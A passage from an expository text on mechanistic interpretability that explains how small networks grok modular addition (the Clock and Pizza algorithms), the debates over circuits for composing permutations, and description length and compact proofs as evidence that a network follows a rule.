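Interventions can only test an algorithm that somebody has already thought of. In a very small network, researchers can also work out the calculation directly from the weights. The best-known example is a network that adds two numbers modulo a prime, giving the remainder after dividing their sum by that prime. Modulo 113, for example, 100 + 20 = 7. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, few enough for a lookup table, so the evidence for a rule has to come from inside the network and from how it learned.

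### Grokking

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these sums and tested it on the rest. The network soon got all the training sums right but kept failing on the others. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%.

Researchers call this late jump *grokking*, after Robert Heinlein's word for an alien kind of deep understanding. Power and colleagues reported it in 2022. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that one researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

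The network keeps changing after it has memorised the training sums because of *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Storing thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than a procedure that covers them all, so weight decay pushes the network towards the procedure. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure. Varma and colleagues tested this explanation further, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). They predicted that a grokked network would go back to memorising if its training continued on a small enough set of examples, and it did.

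### How the Clock algorithm adds

Nanda and colleagues concluded that their network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. The method later became known as the *Clock* algorithm, because people do the same when they add hours on a clock. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1, since 300° plus 90° is 390°, which is one full turn plus 30°, the position of 1 on the clock.

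The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine. Let *p* be the prime and let *k*, the frequency, be a whole number that determines how far apart consecutive numbers are on the circle. With *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Convert *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and do the same for *b*.
2. Combine them with the angle-sum identities:

 cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

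 sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

3. Give each possible answer *c* the score

 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*).

4. Add up the scores from several frequencies and pick the answer with the highest total.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. The score is therefore highest when *c* equals *a* + *b* or differs from it by a multiple of *p*, and the network does not need a separate step to subtract *p*.

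Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, with *k* = 1. Each number is 360°/7, or about 51.4°, further round than the last. So 5 is at 257.1°, with a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of −0.97, and 4 is at 205.7°, with a cosine of −0.90 and a sine of −0.43. The identities give

cosine of the sum = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22

sine of the sum = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97.

These are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, the position of 2. That is the correct answer, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. The table shows the scores for all seven answers, with a second frequency added.

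| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, *k* = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score, *k* = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but its lead over 1 and 3 is only 0.38. The second frequency puts the numbers in a different order around the circle, and the lead grows to 1.60. Extra frequencies matter much more modulo 113. With one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answers score 0.998, so a little noise could push one of them ahead. Nanda and colleagues' network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

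The network adds up five scores, one for each frequency. It computes each score with the same steps for all 12,769 sums, and any one score would identify the right answer every time if the arithmetic were exact. This suggests that the scores are not a collection of heuristics.

### The evidence for the Clock

The first clue was that the network's activations were periodic. Nanda and colleagues broke down the table of weights that represents the input numbers into waves of 56 possible frequencies. Only six frequencies had any appreciable strength, and the later parts of the network used only five of them. Many activations later in the network rose and fell at the same frequencies. This suggested that the network used circles, but did not show how it used them.

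The weights that turn the last internal activations into scores were more informative. If the network uses the algorithm, these weights should consist of ten waves, a cosine and a sine at each of the five frequencies. Those waves matched the weights with an error of less than 0.55%. The weights should also act on cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)), and these formulas explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in the corresponding activations. So the network had computed the angle of the sum before it scored any answers. For 433 of the 512 units in the MLP layer, a formula with only one frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the unit's activation.

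The researchers then ablated frequencies in the output scores. Removing any of the five greatly increased the loss, while removing any other frequency did not increase it. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%. That fall would be very surprising if the network relied on thousands of stored answers, which should be spread over many frequencies. In a stricter test, they deleted the ten directions in the MLP layer that the final weights use. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

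Nanda and colleagues also followed the algorithm through training with two measures. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training sums when those five are missing, so it shows how well the network could do from memory. They found three phases:

- Up to about 1,400 passes, the network memorised. Excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss.
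- From 1,400 to 9,400 passes, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although the network still failed on new sums. It was relying more and more on the circles.
- From 9,400 to 14,000 passes, weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers, and accuracy on new sums jumped.

So the network had built most of the procedure before this showed in its behaviour. But the researchers could calculate these measures only because they knew which frequencies the finished network used, and they could not predict when the jump would happen.

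Each of these findings alone would be fairly weak evidence, but together they trace the same calculation from the input weights to the answer. That is about as direct as evidence for a rule in a trained network has been. But in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier work had not fully explained how the separate units combine to produce a correct answer. In the simple networks they studied, each unit gives a noisy signal at one frequency, and units with the same frequency have their waves shifted by different amounts, spread evenly around the circle. The noise therefore cancels when the units' outputs are added, much as in a majority vote.

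### The Pizza algorithm

Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a very similar network adds in a different way. They trained two transformers on addition modulo 59. One was standard, and in the other they held constant the *attention*, the part of a transformer that decides how much information to take from each position in the input. Both networks learned the task perfectly and arranged the numbers in circles, which is the first clue that a network uses the Clock.

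Step 2 of the Clock requires multiplying a number that depends on *a* by a number that depends on *b*. Attention can do this, because it multiplies the information from each position by a weight that itself depends on the input. The network with fixed attention could not multiply in this way. Zhong and colleagues found that it instead takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle:

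midpoint = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)).

The part in the second bracket depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network has to determine which line. The points closest to each line form two opposite slices of the disc, hence the name *Pizza*.

To get from the half-angle in this formula to the full angle, the network uses absolute values, since |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*. Absolute values are easy for these networks. Their units replace negative numbers with zero, so one unit that receives *x* and another that receives −*x* add up to |*x*|. The final score for an answer *c* is approximately

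|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are. Modulo 7, both 5 + 4 and 3 + 6 equal 2. With *k* = 1, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for both sums, but the Pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 and only 0.22 for 3 + 6. The numbers 3 and 6 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre, where the slices meet. With *k* = 2 the scores are 0.62 and 0.90, so a second circle makes up for the first one's low score on 3 + 6.

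The two algorithms should therefore give different results in several tests. In a Pizza, only the average of the two points matters, so a small shift should change the scores in the same way whichever point is shifted. In a Clock, the effect of shifting one point depends on where the other one is. The score for the right answer should also depend on *a* − *b* in a Pizza but not in a Clock. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence with distance irrelevance, which is 0 when *a* − *b* fully determines the score. They also deleted all but a few of the circles.

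| Test | Fixed attention (Pizza) | Standard transformer (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the effects of shifting *a* and *b* | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

With a single circle left, the Pizza network got only 32.8% of the sums right, and it failed completely at certain values of *a* − *b*. It evidently runs several copies of the algorithm in parallel to correct each other's errors. When the researchers compared the network's scores on each single circle with the two formulas, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation and the Clock formula 75%. If they had tried only the Clock formula, they might well have taken 75% as decent support for it and attributed the rest to noise.

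As Zhong and colleagues increased the strength of attention, they saw a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock. Networks near the boundary may use Pizza on some circles and Clock on others. Many networks used neither in a clean form. By a strict measure, only 34% of the trained one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6% and 12% of deeper ones. Some networks arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. The researchers did not work out what those networks were doing, so the study does not show whether they followed a rule.

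### Composing permutations

A similar dispute arose over a harder task. A mathematical *group* is a set with an operation that combines any two members into a third and that can always be undone. The numbers modulo 113 form a group under addition. So do the 120 ways of shuffling five cards, if combining two shuffles means doing one after the other, though here the order matters, unlike in addition. In the version that *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) uses, the network trains on 40% of the 14,400 pairs of shuffles and has to predict the results of the other 8,640, which are new combinations of shuffles that also appear in training. Networks grok this task too.

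Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such networks use a generalised Clock. *Representation theory* assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations built from the Clock's cosines and sines. On this account, the network looks up the matrices of *a* and *b*, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes *c*. It then scores *c* by adding up the diagonal of the product. The score is highest when the last matrix exactly cancels the first two, which happens when *c* is the right answer.

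Their evidence resembled that of the earlier study. The network for five-card shuffles used two sets of matrices. One set contains single numbers, 1 for shuffles that amount to an even number of swaps and −1 for those that amount to an odd number. The other contains 4 × 4 matrices. Together they explained 85% of the variation in the output scores and practically all of the input weights. Removing the 4 × 4 matrix of the combined shuffle from the internal activations raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55. The researchers reported the same algorithm in networks trained on seven different groups, though networks that differed only in their random starting weights often used different matrices.

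Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found no sign that the network multiplied matrices, apart from the single numbers for even and odd shuffles. Nearly every unit depended on which of a few subsets a shuffle belonged to. These subsets are called *cosets*, and one example is the set of all shuffles that move card 1 to position 5.

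Suppose a unit helps determine whether two shuffles together move card 1 to position 5. The first shuffle moves card 1 to some position, and the second moves whichever card is in some position to position 5. Card 1 ends up in position 5 if these two positions are the same. The unit can check this by giving the five positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 and subtracting the second position's value from the first's, which gives zero if they match. With one such check for each of the 25 combinations of a card and a final position, the network can identify any shuffle.

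Over 99% of the units in 228 networks, trained on shuffles of five or six cards, showed some sign of this dependence on cosets. In 126 of the 128 networks for five cards, removing the units that lacked it left accuracy unchanged. Stander and colleagues also tested a prediction that does not follow from the matrix account. If the network relies on whether a unit's input is zero, taking the input's absolute value should work better than setting negative values to zero, which erases half of the nonzero cases. This change reduced the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They argued that most of Chughtai and colleagues' measurements would be the same under either account, because weights that depend on cosets tend to line up with the same few sets of matrices.

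Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts describe the individual units correctly but don't explain how the units work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not shown how the units multiply matrices, and Stander and colleagues had not explained why a network learns values that keep wrong answers from scoring well.

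According to Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, the network has a small set of points that the matrices only rearrange. For shuffles of four cards, these can be the corners of a tetrahedron. Each unit handles one pair of points, and the circuit needs a unit for every pair. This explains why Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learned one set of 4 × 4 matrices more often than another of the same size. The more common set needs at least 5 points, and so 25 units, while the other needs at least 10 points and 100 units.

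The new account was also incomplete. It supported a proof of at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained on shuffles of five cards. Many of the others lacked some of the pairs or combined them inconsistently. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network in which the coset account could not be true, and got similar results. The original results therefore supported the coset account only weakly, although different results could have refuted it.

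Recent theory supports part of the matrix account. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, proved for a simplified network that, whatever the group, training almost always makes each unit settle on a single basic set of matrices. The network in the proof is trained on every pair and squares its activations, so the theorem does not apply directly to the disputed networks. The theorem also does not show whether the units then multiply matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues proposed.

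I think we can learn more about the method from the dispute than from the success with addition. All three groups could see every weight and test every input, and at least two of them published an account that was plausible but incomplete. Chughtai and colleagues had used ablation to show which parts the network needed, but the network would need the same parts under a rival account. The debate progressed when researchers looked for predictions on which the accounts differ, as Zhong and colleagues had done for the Clock and the Pizza.

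### One algorithm or several

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that some of this variety comes from how the networks are described. It compares them to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a classical method for finding a number from its remainders. Suppose an unknown number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. It must be 3, 10, 17 or another number in that series. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be in the series 10, 23, 36 and so on. These series are called cosets, and only 10 is in both, so the number is 10.

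A prime like 113 cannot be split up this way, but a unit with one frequency responds to numbers that are close together on its circle. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an *approximate coset*. Units with other frequencies pick out other groups, and the right answer stands out because it is the only number that fits them all well. On this view, Clocks and Pizzas are two ways of implementing the same algorithm.

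They tested this on networks with one to four layers and both prime and non-prime moduli. In most cases, they could replace the units with simple waves and the network remained fully accurate, although the later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves. They also proved that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to give the correct answer a clear lead over wrong ones, and the number that networks learned grew at about that rate. When the modulus was 66, which allows exact cosets, the networks favoured the frequencies that produce them.

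*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from geometry. If a network encodes both input angles, its activations lie on the surface of a doughnut, and the Pizza algorithm's disc is a flattened version of that surface.

Saying that a network follows the shared plan is a substantial claim, since a lookup table would not follow it and nothing would limit the table to so few frequencies. But the plan leaves out how a network combines its two inputs, which is where the Clock and the Pizza differ, so we can't tell from the plan alone whether 3 + 6 is harder for the network than 5 + 4. The Clock, the Pizza and the shared plan are all rules, however, so the network follows a rule under any of these descriptions.

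McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on any group. They studied only modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues for permutations, so the conjecture remains to be tested on other groups.

### Obstacles in language models

Stander and colleagues list their advantages, including a small network, a task that mathematicians understand thoroughly and access to every possible input. They could find which cosets a unit responded to by trying all 156 subgroups of the five-card group. Researchers studying a language model have none of these advantages. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token texts, so they can check a proposed algorithm on only a tiny fraction of them.

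The lack of a suitable mathematical language is probably a bigger problem. Nanda and colleagues could recognise the Clock because they broke the weights down into waves, which are the natural components of modular addition. Nobody knows the natural components of summarising a contract or answering a question about history. Researchers do have a candidate for ordinary arithmetic, and some claim that language models add using a version of the Clock, though others dispute this.

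The small networks were also trained on only one task. Most units in Nanda and colleagues' network specialised in a single frequency, whereas language models represent far more features than they have units, so many features share the same units. Beckmann and Queloz conclude from research on language models that these models contain compact procedures alongside memorised text and shallow heuristics. An ablation that removes everything outside a proposed circuit worked well for modular addition because the rest of the network did nothing useful. In a language model, the same ablation would also remove other mechanisms that contribute to the same answer.

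Finally, the work is slow and must be repeated for each network. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that their training measures apply only to one kind of task. Chughtai and colleagues found that two networks with the same design and training data can differ in detail, so a full account of one does not apply to the other.

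## Short descriptions as evidence for a rule

A complete table of sums modulo 113 takes about 87,000 bits, because each of its 12,769 entries is one of 113 numbers, while the Clock algorithm fits in a few lines. Many researchers regard such a short description as a sign that a network has learned a rule, but its value as evidence depends on whether it describes the network's answers or how the network produces them.

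### Counting the bits

The *minimum description length* principle recommends the hypothesis *H* with the smallest total

*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*).

*L*(*H*) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis. *L*(*D* | *H*) is the number needed to state the data to someone who already knows the hypothesis, including the bits needed to correct the hypothesis's errors. Picking one of *n* equally likely options takes log₂ *n* bits.

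If each letter in the 125 three-letter strings that Syst and List read aloud can have any of five sounds in each place, specifying one sound takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. The full list of pronunciations contains 375 sounds and takes about 871 bits, while the fifteen letter rules contain one sound each and take about 35 bits in total. Neither figure includes the bits needed to state the format that both descriptions share, such as the order of the strings and sounds.

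Suppose that some strings are irregular. Identifying an irregular string takes about 7 bits and giving its pronunciation takes another 7, so each exception adds about 14 bits to the description.

| Description | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 rules, no exceptions | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| 15 rules, 10 exceptions | 35 | 139 | 174 |
| 15 rules, 30 exceptions | 35 | 418 | 453 |
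| 15 rules, 60 exceptions | 35 | 836 | 871 |
| Full list | 871 | 0 | 871 |

The rules remain worth stating until about 60 of the strings, nearly half, are exceptions. Counting bits also works for cases between a pure rule and a pure list. The halfway system, which stores two sounds for each of 25 openings and one for each of five final letters, takes about 128 bits.

### Short behaviour and short mechanisms

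List stores 125 separate pronunciations and has no letter rules. It still pronounces every string exactly as the letter rules require, so fifteen rules describe its behaviour perfectly in 35 bits. The description is short because of the spelling system that List learned, and it would be just as short for anything else that learned the same pronunciations. Quine asked which of two equivalent sets of rules guides a speaker, and we can answer that only with a short description of the mechanism, not of the speech.

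Only about 2³⁵ of the roughly 2⁸⁷¹ possible tables of pronunciations follow letter rules, so a lookup table filled at random is very unlikely to match all fifteen rules. But a network that memorises regular pronunciations will also store a table that matches the rules, so these numbers are not evidence against memorisation.

A description of List's mechanism has to cover all 125 entries, because each can change independently. The short description "fill each cell with whatever the letter rules give" explains how to build List but leaves out how it works afterwards.

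Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw the same distinction for explanations of networks. An explanation is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations at each layer. They think understanding always involves compression, but compression alone isn't enough. A zip file, for example, is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand.

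Even a description of a network's internals can be short in the wrong respect. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes short descriptions of a network's activations, of the parameters that matter on a given input, and of the computation itself. Its method is designed to find a short description of the parameters, which the paper treats only as a proxy for a short description of the computation. The difference matters when comparing Syst and List. Syst uses three rules to read "bad" and List uses one entry, so List would look simpler on a measure that counted only the parts in use. List is the more complicated system only if we also count all the parts it stores.

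Counting length also helps with alignment maps. A map can make List pass an interchange test of the letter rules by supplying those rules itself. If we add the map's length to the algorithm's, the total includes the length of those rules.

### Real patterns

Some philosophers use compression to say when a pattern exists. Dennett (1991) gives the best-known account in *Real Patterns*, which is about whether beliefs are real or just a convenient fiction. He began with a simpler case, using six pictures that each had ten rows of ninety black or white dots. One program printed the same five black bars in every picture but added different amounts of random noise.

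Dennett compares pictures of black and white bars that the same program printed with different amounts of noise. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only a few dots are wrong, sending "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions takes far fewer bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone can find that description. In the noisiest picture, describing the bars saves no bits, so Dennett is reluctant to say that they are still there, even though the program printed them.

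An imperfect pattern can therefore be real. In two of the pictures, a quarter of the dots are noise. If this means that 225 dots have the wrong colour, naming them one at a time would take about 2,200 bits, far more than the raw picture. But a code designed for a 25% error rate needs only

900 × (0.25 log₂ 4 + 0.75 log₂ (4/3)) ≈ 730 bits,

plus a few for the bars. Dennett added that we often don't need the exact dots and can simply report "bars with 25% noise".

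A common objection is that this definition counts too many rules as real. In the example of the strings, we could list the exceptions as a group instead of naming each separately, which takes less space when there are many. The fifteen rules would then shorten the description even with 109 exceptions. They would get only 16 of the 125 strings right, and nobody would say that such a speaker followed them. Rules chosen at random would get about one string right, so there is still something to explain, but the definition is easy to satisfy. Several rival descriptions of the same data can also satisfy it, so how much space each one saves is more informative than whether it saves any.

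Dennett noticed that high-level models are much simpler than detailed ones and took them to be compressed versions of the detailed behaviour. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data scientists complicates this inference. A simple model may have discarded the detail instead of encoding it more compactly.

Dennett thought the pattern of a person's beliefs is visible in what the person does. He contrasted this with Jerry Fodor's view that the pattern must be in the structures of the brain. Dennett's test therefore finds the letter rules in List's speech as easily as in Syst's. The test becomes relevant to mechanisms when we apply it to a network's internal states and the effects of changing them.

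### Compact proofs

Syst and List produce identical outputs, but we can distinguish them by the length of the proof that they pronounce all 125 strings correctly. For Syst, we can check its fifteen rules and the step that joins the sounds, while for List we have to check all 125 entries, because any one of them could be wrong while the rest were right.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to score explanations of trained networks. A good explanation can be used to prove, with little computation, a lower bound close to the network's true accuracy.

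Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible lists. They all seemed to work in the same way. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, and the network copies what it attends to. In the list 40, 40, 40, 41, the 41 gets about 53% of the attention.

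The brute-force proof runs the network on every list. A shorter proof uses a mathematical property of the architecture. The network must be right on a list if it is right on certain simpler lists derived from it, each containing at most three different numbers. The shortest proofs also use the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size. They group all numbers well below the maximum together and assume the worst case for that group.

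| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same with cruder worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Checking only the simpler lists takes about four million times less computation than running every list, and it lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. This would be very hard to achieve for a network that stored millions of answers separately. The two proofs that group small numbers use the same understanding of the network, but one guarantees twice as much as the other because the cruder proof adds up the worst cases for different parts of the calculation, even when no single list could produce them together. A low guarantee can therefore come from a clumsy proof as well as from a poor explanation.

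These proofs are stricter than ablations because they must hold even when the unexplained parts take their worst-case values. Errors therefore can't average out, as they sometimes do in causal scrubbing. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee may be too weak to be useful, but it is still true.

The strictness is also the method's main weakness. Suppose a hundred small discrepancies between a network and its explanation can each move a score by 0.01 in either direction. If they are independent, they will typically move it by about 0.1 in total, but a proof that contains no information about how they combine must allow for 1. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention separately, the provable error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short, intelligible reason why such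 noise doesn't build up. If so, a network could follow a rule closely even though proving it would take a lot of computation. They suggest that arguments about typical noise might eventually replace guarantees about the worst case.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues also applied compact proofs to the dispute over networks that combine shuffles of five cards, testing both the coset account and their own. For each account, they built an idealised network that follows it exactly, calculated the margin by which it scores the right answer above the wrong ones, and checked whether the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones by more than that margin. The coset account guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network. Their own account guaranteed high accuracy for nearly half of the networks, in about a third of the time that brute force takes. They regard a high guarantee as strong evidence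 for an account, but they don't regard a low one as strong evidence against it, since someone might find a better way to turn cosets into a proof.

Nobody has yet applied the method to a large language model. The main bottleneck, according to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), is writing the proofs, which researchers have so far done by hand.

### Rare cases in the Pizza network

A short account can also leave out a part of the network that matters on only some inputs. Zhong and colleagues had found that one layer of their Pizza network doubles an angle, but they had established this by running the layer on every input, which is no shorter than a table. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how the layer does it. Each unit responds to a wave shifted by some angle φ and passes on its result with a shift of 2φ. Adding up the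 units is like estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, and the exact area is

∫ max(0, cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)) cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

with φ running from −π to π. The right-hand side is the score that the network needs for each possible answer *c*.

The rectangles' actual error was 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. Without trying every sum, Yip and colleagues could prove only an upper bound of 48% to 70%. A bound below 100% is informative, but this one leaves most of the layer's accuracy unexplained. Accounting for how gaps between some rectangles offset overlaps between others would have taken too much computation.

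They also found a puzzle in the network's output scores. The Pizza formula explained 86% of their variation, while the Clock formula explained 98%, even though this network could not carry out the Clock's multiplication. The difference came from weaker waves in the same units, at twice the main frequency. These contribute a term proportional to

−cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The Pizza's own score contains the factor |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, which falls to zero when *a* and *b* are opposite each other on the circle. The extra term favours the right answer most strongly at that point. With a weight of 0.4, for example, it keeps the combined factor between 0.40 and 0.71, whereas the Pizza's factor alone ranges from 0 to 1. Someone who dismissed the weaker waves as noise would underestimate the network on the sums where those waves help most.

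The minimum description length principle cannot reveal exceptions to a rule that are absent from the data, because they add nothing to *L*(*D* | *H*), the length of the data's description given the hypothesis. If a network computes quus, which differs from addition only for numbers outside the data, plain addition will still be the shorter hypothesis.

### The choice of description language

The number of exceptions that the letter rules could accommodate rose from about 60 to about 110 when we listed the exceptions as a group, although the strings had not changed. Critics of description length object more generally that a description's length depends on the language we write it in.

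The choice of language can change the length of a description only by a limited amount. Given a program that translates one general-purpose language into another, a description in the second language never has to be longer than the original plus the translator. Only a very contrived language would reverse the 836-bit gap between the rules and the full list, because it would need much of the list built into it beforehand. Dennett considered a similar trick, in which the sender identifies a picture just by its name, "F". He pointed out that a general system needs a name for every possible picture, which requires names of up to 900 bits. But when two hypotheses are nearly the same length, the choice of language can determine which is shorter. For example, quus is shorter than addition in a language that has quus as a basic operation. Description length is therefore much better evidence against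 a lookup table than against a close rival to the rule.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compare three ways of measuring simplicity, which are counting the entities in an explanation, counting its bits, and finding the length of the shortest program that generates it. These can favour different explanations. For example, a *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a network's activations as combinations of features from a learned dictionary. Researchers have usually preferred to use as few features as possible at a time, but this favours a large dictionary of very narrow features, in the extreme case one for every input, as in List. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that counting bits instead avoided unwanted splitting of features and gave a principled way to choose the dictionary's size.

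Their wider aim is to say what makes one explanation of a network better than another. They draw on four accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science and give most weight to simplicity, success on new data and being *hard to vary*. An explanation *E* is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

log(probability of the data given *E*) − complexity of *E*.

When both terms are measured in bits, this is the description-length formula with its sign reversed. The letter rules do well by this standard. Changing the sound in one rule doesn't shorten the rule but makes the pronunciations of 25 strings wrong, and correcting them would take about 350 bits. Changing one entry in List affects only one string.

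Another of their virtues, *co-explanation*, measures how much better an explanation predicts all the data together than each item separately. Suppose we know that a speaker uses letter rules but not which sounds the rules assign. Stating one pronunciation then takes about 7 bits, so stating all 125 separately would take 871 bits. Stating them together takes only 35 because the strings share letters, so the letter rules have 836 bits of co-explanation. An explanation that gives each string its own arbitrary pronunciation has no co-explanation.

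The letter rules would get the same score if the pronunciations came from a list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi avoid this problem by requiring an explanation to describe real parts of the network and the causal steps between them before they compare its virtues with those of other explanations. They rate compact proofs highly because the method favors explanations that are both accurate and simple, but they consider the right measure of simplicity an open question.

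In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) treat explanation as a trade-off between faithfulness and complexity. They propose restructuring a network into simpler parts without altering its function. This could make networks much easier to study, but the result needs to be checked against the original network, because a restructuring that preserved only the outputs could replace a collection of heuristics with a rule.

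### Whether training finds short algorithms

Most possible networks probably have no short algorithm to find. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, defines an algorithm as a finite diagram of states joined by labelled operations. An algorithm *A* is *succinct* for a program *P* if

size(*A*) ≤ *f*(size(*P*)),

where *f*(*n*) grows more slowly than *n*. If *f* is the square root, for example, a program of a billion bits needs an algorithm of no more than about 32,000 bits.

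As programs get larger, the proportion with a succinct algorithm tends to zero, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long programs. Fewer than one in 512 programs of a given length can have a description at least 10 bits shorter, and this limit halves for each further bit saved. Seiller concludes that we should not expect a succinct algorithm for generic settings of a network's parameters.

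A short description of a network's algorithm is evidence for a rule only if the set of basic operations and the method of turning an algorithm back into a program are both fixed. Otherwise, the single step "do what this network does" would count as a short algorithm for any network.

However, training does not choose parameters at random. Very few of the possible pronunciation tables follow letter rules, but a learner who hears regular speech will end up with one of them. Seiller leaves open whether trained networks contain succinct algorithms that researchers could recover. If short algorithms are as rare as the counting argument implies, one that matches a network's internal steps is unlikely to match by coincidence.

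Training rewards correct output and sometimes small weights. Small weights favoured a compact procedure in the networks that grokked modular addition, but they are not the same as a short program. A network can spread one procedure over hundreds of units, or run several copies that correct each other's errors, as the Pizza network does. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) warns that even if a network's weights initially implement an explicit algorithm, ordinary training may move them to values with no clear relation to that algorithm.

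## Two disputed cases: addition in language models and Othello

A language model can answer "226 − 68 =" in a single pass, without writing out any steps. Two groups of researchers studied how largely the same models do this. One group concluded that the models use a bag of heuristics, and the other that they use the Clock algorithm, which small networks use to add numbers modulo a prime. Researchers disagree in a similar way about a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello.

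### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 and two older open models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. It concentrated on the smaller Llama, which has 8 billion weights and treats every number below 1,000 as a single token. This model receives 226 as one symbol, without the separate digits that children use to add column by column.

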